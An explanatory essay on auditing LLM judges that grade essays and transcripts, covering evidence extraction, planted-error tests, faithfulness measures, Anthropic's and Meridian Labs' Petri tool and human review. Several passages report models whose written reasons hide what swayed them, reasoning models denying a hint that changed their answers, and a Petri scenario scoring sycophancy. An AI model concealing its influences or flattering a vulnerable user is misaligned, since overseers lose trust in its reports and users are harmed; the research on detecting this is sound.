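Different criteria can need different kinds of evidence. When RULERS turns a rubric into a checklist, it assigns each item one of four types. The examples below come from an essay that urges readers to join the Seagoing Cowboys, a group that helped people after the Second World War.

| Where the evidence is | Example of a checklist item | What the judge must supply |
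|---|---|---|
| In one sentence | The essay takes a clear position | A quotation and its sentence number |
| In a paragraph | The essay explains how the evidence supports the position | A passage and its paragraph number |
| Across the whole text | The essay keeps an overall focus and flow | A short diagnosis with supporting passages |
| Hard to point to | The essay is readable enough for the task | Lower confidence or a request for human review |

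These rules avoid a common mistake of demanding a quotation for everything and accepting whatever the judge finds. But they check less as the criteria become broader. For the item on flow, the judge wrote that the essay had an introduction, reasons and a conclusion but progressed in a formulaic way. As evidence, it quoted "for a few different reasons" and the opening of the last paragraph. The program can confirm that both passages are in the essay, but they don't show that the essay is formulaic.

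In the same example, all eight pieces of evidence counted as valid, including the one for readability, which had no quotation. A report of "100% valid evidence" should therefore include the number of items the system checked against the text. Hong and colleagues illustrate their checks on one essay but don't report how often quotations passed overall.

The model also chooses what type of evidence each item needs. Across three conversions of the ASAP 2.0 essay rubric, GPT-4o classified an average of 6 of the 20 items as needing evidence from one sentence, 7 from a paragraph and 7 from the whole text. It never classified an item's evidence as hard to point to, although the rubric covers qualities such as insight.

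### Criteria that no quotation can prove

Suppose a rubric requires a counterargument and the judge reports that the essay has none. The judge can't prove this with a quotation, because the evidence is the whole essay. But a single quotation could show that the judge is wrong, so the designer can add a separate call that looks for the passage closest to a counterargument. If that call finds a passage, the judge has to explain why it doesn't count. If it finds nothing, the record should contain "none found" and an empty quotation field, so that the judge doesn't fill the field with an irrelevant sentence.

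A model that finds no evidence in an essay may have missed some. People can estimate how often this happens by reading a sample of the essays marked "none found".

Weak organisation is different because the evidence is present but spread over the whole text. RULERS asks the judge to briefly summarise each paragraph and identify its topic sentence, which produces an outline. A teacher can compare the outline with the essay and see, for instance, that the second and fifth paragraphs make the same point. Whether this repetition deserves a lower score is still a matter of judgment.

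### When one model checks another

A second model's approval of an extract shows only that the two models agree, and they may share a mistake. A model that accepts "be more careful" as a specific improvement during extraction may accept it again when it checks the extract, and a different model may do the same if it was trained on similar text. Rao and Callison-Burch found that newer judges tend to agree more with one another than with people.

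A third model used to check the second would need checking too. Code can check existence without a model, but for support and omission, the checker needs a test with answers that don't come from another model. One way is to plant errors and count how many the checker finds.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, did this with American legal documents. They took 1,000 excerpts from court briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. Some citations referred to cases that don't exist, and others had the wrong case name or page. In some quotations, a model replaced one or two words with synonyms. It also rewrote some descriptions of rulings so that they were wrong. The benchmark includes another 300 descriptions that language models had written, most of which were wrong without being altered.

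Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest F1 score, 68.8%, when it ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with access to a legal database and the web. Its precision was 76.1% and its recall was 62.8%. GPT-5, in an agent the researchers built, found more of the errors but raised many more false alarms, with a recall of 84.4%, a precision of 40.8% and an F1 of 55.0%. The table shows the percentage of each kind of error the two systems found.

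| Error | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | GPT-5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Case doesn't exist | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Wrong case name | 83.8 | 100.0 |
| Wrong page | 3.6 | 52.8 |
| Altered quotation | 71.7 | 95.2 |
| Misrepresented ruling | 66.4 | 83.2 |

Both systems detected nonexistent cases better than wrong descriptions of real ones. Wrong page citations were the hardest errors to detect, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. That wouldn't matter in an exam where the program has the whole answer. The test included no current models, so the best score would probably be higher with newer ones.

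Missing sources also caused false alarms. The test set had 132 correct citations that couldn't be found in the free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 66% of them as errors, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The stronger systems more often looked for the case elsewhere.

The scoring rule was lenient. A reported passage counted as correct if it contained a planted error or was part of one, so a system could get credit for marking a whole paragraph. Recall was the number of correct reports divided by the number of errors, so two reports of the same error could make up for missing another.

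Planting errors also relies on the original text being correct. The checkers found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made, such as misspelled case names. These would have counted as false alarms if Liu and colleagues hadn't reviewed the reports by hand and corrected the reference.

### Planted errors and human samples in grading

A similar test for a staged grader could work as follows:

1. Teachers check a few hundred extracts and correct them.
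2. A program plants one known error in some of them. It invents a quotation, cuts "not" from a real one or deletes a relevant passage.
3. The checker reviews both the altered and the unaltered extracts without knowing which are which.
4. The tester calculates, for each kind of error, how many the checker found, and how many correct extracts it rejected.

Results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because a checker that finds every invented quotation may still miss most deletions. The share of extracts with planted errors also affects how many of the checker's rejections are correct. Suppose a checker finds 90% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct extracts. If half of 1,000 extracts have errors, it rejects 450 bad and 25 good ones, so 95% of its rejections are correct. If only 2% have errors, as might happen in practice, it rejects 18 bad and 49 good ones, so only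 27% of its rejections are correct.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones models make, so people need to check a random sample of real extracts, including ones the checker approved. Reviewing only the rejected extracts would reveal false alarms but not the errors the checker missed.

The sample has to be fairly large to rule out rare errors. If 3% of the approved extracts were wrong, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 100 extracts is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%. Equally good evidence that it is below 1% would require checking about 300 extracts and finding no errors.

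## Checking that the score follows from the evidence

Suppose a student answers the plastics question with "Plastic B stretched the most. They should do a third trial." The judge copies both sentences exactly, records one valid conclusion and one valid improvement, and gives 3 points, although the rubric gives only 2 for this evidence. The quotations still pass every check, because they appear in the answer, support the judge's claims about them and leave nothing out.

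Code can catch this mistake by calculating the score from the record, but it will miss a judge that gives the right score for some other reason. If the judge gives 2 points to every two-sentence answer, its score fits the evidence here, but a student who earns 3 points in two sentences will get only 2.

*Evidence use* means that the score depends on the extracted evidence. A judge can quote the relevant passages accurately and still base its score on something else, such as the answer's length. To test for evidence use, a tester has to change the evidence, have the judge score the answer again, and see whether the score changes.

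### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Judges sometimes reach correct verdicts for reasons that don't support them. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B and a Gemma model looked for answers that relied on an outdated clause of a document. When any objection counted as a catch, Qwen caught 62% of the faulty answers and Gemma 76%. When the objection had to be that the clause was no longer in force, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. Almost every objection named the right clause, so checking only the cited passage would have missed the problem. The percentages are rough, because a human annotator agreed with the scoring program on only 35 of 50 replies.

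In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a good answer and one with a planted error. On a set of hard pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations supported 92% of its correct choices, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's supported 44%. The samples were small, with 95% intervals of 75% to 100% and 11% to 78%, respectively. Another model assessed the explanations, and a human check found that model slightly too strict.

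Asking for evidence doesn't necessarily prevent such cases. In Singh's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model classified 2.6% of ordinary judgments as right for the wrong reason, compared with 3.8% when the judge gave evidence in the same reply and 4.3% under the evidence lock.

### Four ways to change the evidence

The table shows four tests applied to the longer plastics answer, which deserves 3 points for its conclusion and its two suggestions, to run a third trial and to use equal weights.

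| Test | Change | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove "They should do a third trial" | 2 |
| Replacement | Put "They should explain the procedure more thoroughly", from another answer, in its place | 2 |
| Reversal | Change "Plastic B stretched the most" to "Plastic B stretched the least" | 2 |
| Extracts alone | Keep only the three quotations | 3 |

Each test needs a control, since any edit to the text might change the judge's score. For deletion, the tester can remove a sentence of similar length that earns no points. For replacement, the tester can substitute an equally good suggestion, such as measuring every piece from the same starting length. The score should stay the same in both cases.

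The tester also has to decide whether to change only the record or the answer as well. If the scoring step receives both, a quotation deleted from the record still appears in the answer. A judge that still gives credit for the quoted passage may be correcting the record, as the designer intended, or ignoring it. Changing both texts shows whether the passage affects the score, while changing only the record shows whether the record does.

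Flags and counts also need to match the edited evidence. If the tester deletes a quotation but leaves "improvement_count: 2" in the record, the scoring step can still use that count. An unchanged score would then suggest that the quotations don't affect scoring, when the count may have kept the score the same.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned deletion and scoring from extracts alone into two measures. They designed these for models that classify a text and mark the passages behind the decision. Let $x$ be the full text, $r$ the extracted passages and $x \setminus r$ the text without them. If the model's original decision is $j$, and $m(x)_j$ is the probability it gave that decision, then

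$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

High comprehensiveness means the model loses confidence when the passages are removed. Low sufficiency means the model stays nearly as confident when it sees only the passages, so lower is better for this measure.

Suppose a judge scores the plastics answer from three versions of the text, with these invented probabilities:

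| Text | Probability of 3 points |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.90 |
| Answer without the three quotations | 0.05 |
| The three quotations alone | 0.80 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both results suggest that these passages drive the score.

Evidence that a judge relies on the right words doesn't show that it uses its written record. Suppose that, given the full answer, the judge gives 3 points with a probability of 0.90 when it also has the record and 0.88 when the record is empty. It finds the words again in the answer, so a teacher who corrected the record would hardly affect the score.

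DeYoung and colleagues also found that a model can highlight the right words without relying on them. A small neural network read articles about clinical trials and classified the effect of a treatment. One method of ranking words by their importance to the network scored 0.506 out of 1 for agreement with the passages people had marked, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as the −0.001 for random words. The network was much weaker than a current LLM judge and classified the articles poorly, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in grading.

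### What the measures can miss

Comprehensiveness can be low even when the judge used the passage. If a student suggests three valid improvements and the rubric requires only two, deleting one should leave the score unchanged at 3. Testers can deal with this by deleting passages both one at a time and together.

Comprehensiveness can also be high because removing quotations leaves unnatural text. Without its three quotations, the plastics answer reads "It never says how much weight they hung on each piece, so". A judge might lower the score because the text is unfinished. Replacing a passage with one from another answer keeps the text readable, although the new passage may not fit the context.

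A judge that ignores evidence can still have perfect sufficiency. If it gives every text 3 points, it will give the extract 3 points too. Its comprehensiveness would be zero, so the two measures should be used together. Both also favour long extracts, because an extract that copies the whole answer gives the judge everything it had before, and removing that extract leaves nothing to score. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compared their results with those for randomly chosen words.

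A strong judge may score an answer correctly with an empty record and still use the record when it has one, so putting a wrong entry in the record is a more informative test than deleting a correct one. The same problem may affect an early test by Lanham and colleagues, which removed a model's written reasoning and treated the reasoning as an afterthought if the answer stayed the same. By this measure, models with more than 13 billion parameters seemed to become less faithful as they grew. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) raises the possibility that the test partly measures accuracy, since a capable model may reach the same answer without writing anything down.

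The probabilities may be useless if the judge reasons before it scores. In *Cherry-pick Override*, gpt-oss-120b judged factual claims by writing one to three sentences and then a verdict. It gave the verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 usable replies, because the sentences before it had already determined the verdict. For such judges, testers can repeat the scoring from the start and compare the average scores.

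### Scoring from extracts alone

When a system scores only from extracts, the tester knows which passages the scoring step received. DeYoung and colleagues therefore consider such systems inherently faithful, provided that the extracting and scoring parts are independent.

If a grader's scoring step receives only the extracted passages, the rest of the student's answer does not reach it directly. But the extraction step can still select passages that fit an initial judgment, so the score may depend on an extract that misrepresents the answer.

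Singh's evidence lock lowered agreement with people and also made verdicts more sensitive to the order of the two answers. The share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9.5 percentage points higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0 points higher for GPT-5 than with a single reply that included evidence. Singh didn't measure sufficiency directly, because the verdicts were compared with human preferences rather than with each judge's own verdict on the full texts.

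### Listing counterevidence and ruling against it

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Haoran Xu tested whether judges given mixed evidence reach the verdict it warrants. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with human-gathered evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The prompt contained a detailed explanation of "conflicting", an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and three examples.

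Four judges chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21.3% to 48.0% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. They had received the evidence for both sides, so a failed search can't explain the errors. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N95 use by people with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

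Xu then split the task into two calls. In the first, the judge listed the evidence for and against the claim without giving a verdict. In the second, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and chose a verdict under the same instructions as before. The table shows how often judges wrongly chose a direction on conflicting claims, and how many of the remaining errors went against evidence the judge itself had listed.

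| Judge | Errors without list | Errors with list | Errors against listed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 |

The figures without a list differ slightly from the range above because this comparison includes only claims with a usable verdict in both versions, which excludes a few. In the last column's cases, the median number of opposing items was two for every judge, so the judges weren't just overlooking a single remark.

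Listing reduced errors for three judges. Mistral made more errors with listing, but the increase could be due to chance. The lists affected verdicts, though not always for the better. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 24 of its 44 original errors and made 7 new ones, while Mistral corrected 14 of 32 and made 19 new ones.

Part of the improvement came from judges calling evidence conflicting more often, whether or not it was. Xu checked this on 100 claims with one-sided evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called 9% of them conflicting without a list and 20% with one. This 11-percentage-point increase almost equals its improvement on the conflicting claims, so the judge mostly used the label more often and got little better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 5.1% to 8.2%, which could be chance. Only gpt-oss-120b made fewer errors on conflicting claims without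 wrongly calling more one-sided claims conflicting.

Two of the judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it separately. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra quoted evidence on both sides for 29 of the 44 claims it had got wrong, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. They reported a conflict for only 8% and 12%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. The check was too unreliable for the other two judges, and it can't show that a judge had detected the conflict when it chose its original verdict.

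Instructions had a larger effect than lists. When the prompt gave only a brief definition of each label, the judges wrongly chose a direction on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. This suggests telling a grader exactly how mixed evidence affects the score, such as how to score an essay with a strong argument and a serious factual error, because an instruction to list strengths and weaknesses leaves that decision to the grader.

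All these error rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable for conflicting evidence. Annotators' overall agreement on verdicts had a kappa of 0.62, but there is no separate figure for the "conflicting" label. Xu began an independent review but completed only a trial with 20 claims, in which one reviewer marked three claims as conflicting and the other marked two others. Some apparent errors may therefore be defensible verdicts, especially on vague claims or claims without a date.

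The models also ran with private reasoning off or at a minimum, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length. Xu did not repeat each judgment to measure random variation. When two hosting services ran gpt-oss-120b with the same prompt, they returned the same verdict on only 78% of claims. The difference in error rate between the services was about as large as the improvement from listing evidence.

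### When extra evidence leaves accuracy unchanged

Adding good evidence to the prompt may make no measurable difference. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematical statements in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Qwen3.5-122B judged whether the formal statements matched their plain-language descriptions.

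The researchers then gave the judge formal evidence about each statement, such as a counterexample or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other. Accuracy was 0.845 without this evidence and 0.840 with it. They attribute the lack of improvement to the judge already rejecting most of the statements that the evidence counted against. Without the evidence, it had rejected 40 of the 47 statements that had a counterexample or contradictory assumptions.

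That left only seven of nearly 1,500 verdicts for this evidence to change. When a program automatically rejected those seven statements based on the evidence, five verdicts became correct and two became incorrect by the dataset's labels, and accuracy rose only to 0.847. Even a judge that followed this evidence perfectly would have gained almost no accuracy, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't show that Qwen ignored it. Giving the judge a false counterexample would better test whether it uses such evidence.

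*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that giving a judge extra source material raised the share of errors it found by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence of an error lay entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the text. An extraction step only copies what is already in a student's answer, so the extract may add little to accuracy for a judge that reads the answer well, even if it makes the grade easier to check.

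### Written reasons that leave out the cause

The same problem appeared earlier in research on chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added text favouring a particular answer to their prompts. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their written reasoning didn't mention the added text. Later studies extended this finding to models trained to reason. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which such models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answers.

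LLM judges can also give reasons that leave out what influenced their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges compare 100 pairs of creative texts and 100 pairs of factual answers, with a false label on each text. Claude 3 Haiku chose a creative text 71 percentage points more often when it was labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 than when the labels were swapped. GPT-4o's preference shifted by 16 points. The dates never appeared in either judge's reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found similar shifts, again with no mention of the labels.

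Mentioning the label didn't remove its influence. On the factual answers, Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in 57% of its reasons and Gemma-3-27B in 46%, yet their choices shifted by 32 and 37 points. The prompt listed the choice before the reason, so the models probably came up with their reasons after choosing. The experiment shows that these reasons were poor evidence of what caused the choice, but it doesn't test reasoning written beforehand.

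Written reasoning may still have affected an answer even if it leaves out another influence. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave three small models hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many tests and 60% in one. The reasoning had affected those answers without mentioning the hint, so Zaman and Srivastava argue that it was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

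### What carries over to extracted evidence

Extracted evidence reveals even less about such influences, because it contains only passages from the answer. A judge swayed by a label, neat formatting or polished prose can copy every relevant sentence without showing what swayed it. The quotations would be accurate but would not fully explain the score.

Testers can look for these influences by keeping the evidence fixed and changing something else. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) tested four models this way in a system that flags suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. The judge received evidence and a risk score from another program. When the evidence consisted of anonymous features that the judge couldn't interpret, the verdict depended on whether the risk score was 0.10 or 0.90. The judge also followed the score when readable evidence contradicted it, though partly because the system's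 prompt told it to match its verdict to the risk level. A staged grader could have the same weakness if its record includes a comment such as "excellent answer" or a provisional mark beside the quotations.

With separate calls, a tester can find out whether an influence enters at extraction or scoring, which is much harder when the judge reasons inside a single reply. Suppose an answer is labeled as coming from a student in the advanced class. The tester can run the extraction step with and without the label, then have the scoring step grade both records without seeing the label or the answer. If the scores differ consistently over repeated runs, the label has influenced what the judge extracted. The tester can then give the scoring step one fixed record, with and without the label. A difference here would mean that the label affects the scoring itself, even if the quotations are accurate.

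## What human reviewers can check in a staged grade

A student who disputes a grade usually can't rerun the judge on altered evidence, as a tester can. The student and the teacher handling the complaint depend on what the system saved when it graded the answer. If it saved only "2 out of 3", the teacher has to grade the answer again. A fuller record lets the teacher look for the step that went wrong.

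### What an audit record contains

Suppose a judge gives 2 points to the longer plastics answer, which deserves 3. A useful record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Student's answer | "Plastic B stretched the most. They should do a third trial. It never says how much weight they hung on each piece, so they should use the same weight every time." |
| Rubric | Version 3, full text |
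| Conclusion | Sentence 1, "Plastic B stretched the most": valid |
| First improvement | Sentence 2, "They should do a third trial": valid |
| Second improvement | Sentence 3, "they should use the same weight every time": not valid, too vague |
| Rule | 1 point for a valid conclusion, plus 1 for each valid improvement, up to 2 |
| Score | 2 |
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and full prompts |

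Teachers may revise a rubric after reading the first answers, so they need to know which version the judge applied. For example, version 4 might accept an improvement that version 3 rejected. With the model version and prompts as well, someone can repeat the grading and find other answers graded with the same setup.

The rule for combining scores can be more complicated than addition. Multi Trait Specialization rescales each essay's score relative to the others in the set, so the record would also have to include the set's lowest and highest averages. For RULERS, it would have to include the calibration formula.

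### Tracing the missing point

The mistake in this record is in a criterion decision. The judge found the right passage but marked it "not valid", although a stated, equal weight counts as an improvement under the Connecticut booklet. If the teacher changes the decision to "valid", the score under the rule is 3 points.

The same wrong score could have two other causes:

- **Extraction:** The entry for the second improvement is "none found". The teacher has to reread the answer to find sentence 3, because none of the judge's entries point to it.
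- **Aggregation:** All three decisions are "valid", but the score is still 2. The teacher only has to add up the points to notice the mistake.

The cause of an error also determines which other grades need checking. An aggregation error probably affects every answer with the same decisions, and a program can recalculate those scores without calling the model again. A wrong decision about equal weights may affect everyone who suggested them, so the teacher can search the other records for similar quotations. That search won't find extraction errors, because the judge never quoted the passages it missed.

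This kind of tracing works only if the score follows from the record. If the scoring model could also read the answer, it may have withheld the point for a reason that isn't in the record.

### How Petri's judge cites evidence

Petri is an open-source tool for testing how AI models behave. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess each of its Claude models since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, now develops it. In each test, a model called the auditor plays out a scenario with the model being tested, called the target. A judge model then grades the transcript.

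In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada. If the target urges caution, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a milder request. In the sample judgment, the target gets 6 out of 10 for sycophancy because it helped with the milder request.

The judge reads a transcript in which every message is numbered. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge writes a summary, a list of highlights, and scores from 1 to 10 with justifications that cite message numbers. A reviewer who doubts a score can read the cited messages. Some may be in parts of the conversation that the auditor abandoned, since the judge reads those too.

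The reviewer can't recalculate the 6, though, because the judge assigns it as an overall rating and no rule converts the highlights into a score. If the same scenario runs several times, the program averages the scores by default, and the reviewer can check that average.

It is also unclear whether Petri's judge extracts evidence before scoring. Anthropic's *Scorer*, which documents an earlier version, lists the judge's outputs as scores, summary, justification and citations, but doesn't specify the order in which they are written. If the scores come first, the citations can't have influenced them, although private reasoning might have. Anthropic's *Transcripts* explains that the earlier version saved every judging attempt, so a reviewer could find out the order by reading the judge's raw replies.

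### When a citation doesn't match

In the earlier version of Petri, a citation consists of one or more passages, each with a message ID, the exact quoted text and its character position "if found", according to Anthropic's *Transcript System*. When the program can't find the quoted text, the position stays empty. The documentation doesn't mention any further consequence, such as dropping the citation or flagging the score. Anthropic's *Scorers* lists three retries by default for the judge but doesn't specify whether a failed match triggers one. A reviewer should therefore look for citations with quoted text but no position.

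The current version cites message numbers. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains how a program links such numbers to the original messages, but not what happens if the judge cites a message that doesn't exist. As with sentence numbers, a wrong number can also point to a real message that doesn't support the claim.

If a score is disputed, a user can have a different judge model score the saved transcript and keep the old scores beside the new ones. The earlier version's metadata had fields for the auditor and target models but none for the judge model or the rubric version. The saved judge messages probably provide some of this missing information, since the judge's prompt includes the scoring criteria.

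These features are documented, but their benefits remain largely unmeasured. For example, Anthropic's documentation says the format of the transcripts makes citations more reliable, but it gives no figures and does not report whether reviewers find more wrong scores when they have citations. Anthropic advises users who write their own criteria to read a sample of transcripts and check the scores by hand.

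### Do visible quotations help people find mistakes?

No published study appears to have compared reviewers of LLM grades who saw a score alone, a score with an explanation, or a score with quotations. The closest experiments are about fact-checking, where people decide whether an AI's answer is correct.

In two studies of AI-assisted fact-checking, explanations tended to make people rely on the AI too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI assistant improved people's accuracy, but that they relied on it too much when it displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Their trust was more appropriate when it displayed only search results and evidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also reported that people relied too much on a model when it was convincingly wrong.

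Evidence alone can instead make reviewers too sceptical. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI answers using only the source PDF, the most relevant passages, or an LLM's explanation. Compared with people who had only the PDF, those given explanations accepted the AI's answers more often, while those given passages accepted them less often and tended to be too sceptical. A teacher with the same tendency might overturn correct grades.

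The participants didn't trust the explanation itself more than the passages or the PDF, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more. Asking reviewers whether they trust an explanation may therefore not reveal how it affects them.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the effect of showing people an AI's two most likely answers on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. A reviewer is most useful when the judge is wrong, and this kind of help did little in those cases.

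Reviewers may also ignore the evidence they receive. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more used its evidence less (correlation −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation is modest, and some people may have lost trust because they checked the evidence and found a mistake. The study also suggests that explanations help people see whether the AI interpreted the evidence correctly. A grading system could show the quotations first and reveal the judge's reasons only after the reviewer has decided.

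There is less evidence about whether reviewers save time. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) cites a study by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text reduced the time legal experts spent editing summaries. The highlighting also increased the experts' trust, so the time saved may partly come from less careful checking.

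These results may not apply to grading. Fact-checkers often need evidence because they don't know the answer, while a teacher can read a student's three-sentence answer in seconds. Quotations are more likely to help with a long essay or a Petri transcript.

A direct test could follow the design of *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), in which 19 students each judged eight mathematics answers without a justification and eight with one. The two kinds were mixed, and nobody saw the same item twice. A grading study would add a third condition with quotations and include grades known to be wrong. It would measure how many wrong grades people found, how many correct ones they changed, and how long they took.

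### What the DualGraph review measured

In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review an LLM judge's decisions and reported very high agreement. The judge scores reports written by their system, DualGraph, which researches questions online. For the review, they sampled five reports by DualGraph and five by OpenAI Deep Research, with 254 rubric criteria in total.

Five annotators read each report and a reference report, without knowing which system had written them. They marked the judge's score and reasoning on each criterion as reasonable or unreasonable. Of their 1,270 decisions, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable", and all five agreed that the judgment was reasonable on 225 criteria (88.6%).

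These figures measure how often annotators accepted the judge's score. The annotators gave no scores of their own, so the study doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same score as the judge. Suppose an annotator would give a report 6 out of 10 but considers anything from 5 to 8 reasonable. The annotator would accept an 8 from the judge, even though it is two points higher than their own score.

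Independent scores can reveal this kind of bias. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people who had not seen the judge's scores rated work that participants had produced with LLMs. The judge's average was 0.33 points higher than theirs for work produced with GPT models and 0.15 points higher for work produced with Claude models. If the raters had only marked each of the judge's scores as reasonable or not, they might have accepted nearly all of them.

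Seeing the judge's output first can also change people's opinions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this the rubber-stamp effect and cites experiments in which people conformed to a model's assessment even when it was demonstrably wrong. The paper adds that fatigue and repetition make passive agreement more likely. In the DualGraph review, each annotator assessed 254 scores, all with written justifications.

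The annotators rarely agreed on which judgments were unreasonable. Their 32 rejections fell on 29 different criteria, so on at least 26 of these, only one of the five annotators objected. Their agreement of 0.95 on Gwet's AC1 is also less informative than it looks, because that measure stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Fleiss' kappa for the same verdicts is below 0.1, though kappa is hard to interpret when so few verdicts are negative.

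*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests measuring the rubber-stamp effect by comparing labels people produce on their own with model labels people have verified. For DualGraph, one group could score the criteria before seeing the judge's output, while another reviewed the output as the original annotators did. Researchers could also insert some wrong scores with plausible reasoning. If annotators accepted most of those too, the 97.5% would be weak evidence of the judge's accuracy.

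*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that earlier scores can help calibrate human raters whose individual ratings are noisy. A school could reasonably show teachers the judge's scores when they settle final grades, but should hide them when measuring the judge's accuracy.

### Reading full texts without the extracts

The judge's quotations and decisions can all be correct, and the score can follow from them, even if the judge left out a relevant part of the student's answer. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to read the full answer.

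Petri's design makes the judge's omissions easy to miss. According to Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri*, the viewer lists the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour first. This helps reviewers find bad behaviour, but if the judge overlooks a harmful message, the transcript may get a low score and end up near the bottom. *Interpreting Results* also describes a justification only for scores above 1, so a wrong score of 1 may come with no citation to check.

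Farzi and colleagues' prototype shows lawyers some of the facts that a summary of a witness's testimony leaves out. One model lists the key facts in the testimony, and another marks each as present, partly present or missing in the summary. A lawyer can click on a missing fact to read the original passage. But a fact that the first model overlooked won't appear in the list, and Farzi and colleagues don't test whether lawyers catch more omissions with the prototype.

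To find omissions that no model has flagged, people need to read some full texts before they see any of the judge's output:

1. A program draws a random sample of answers from every score level.
2. A reviewer reads each answer in full, marks the relevant passages and scores every criterion.
3. The reviewer opens the judge's record and compares the passages, decisions and score.
4. Where they differ, a second reviewer decides who was right, without knowing which decision came from the judge.

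Reviewers can sample more low-scoring answers, because those students may have lost points when the judge missed evidence. They still need to check some high-scoring answers, since the judge may have missed a sentence that contradicts the student's conclusion.

An estimate of the overall error rate has to correct for this uneven sampling. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers have low scores. Reviewers read 60 of these and find missed evidence in 6, or 10%. They also read 40 of the other 800 and find it in 1, or 2.5%. The estimated total is 0.10 × 200 + 0.025 × 800 = 40 answers, or 4%. Dividing the 7 errors by the 100 answers in the sample would give 7%, which is too high because low-scoring answers are overrepresented in the sample. The 4% is still a rough estimate, since half of it depends on a single error.
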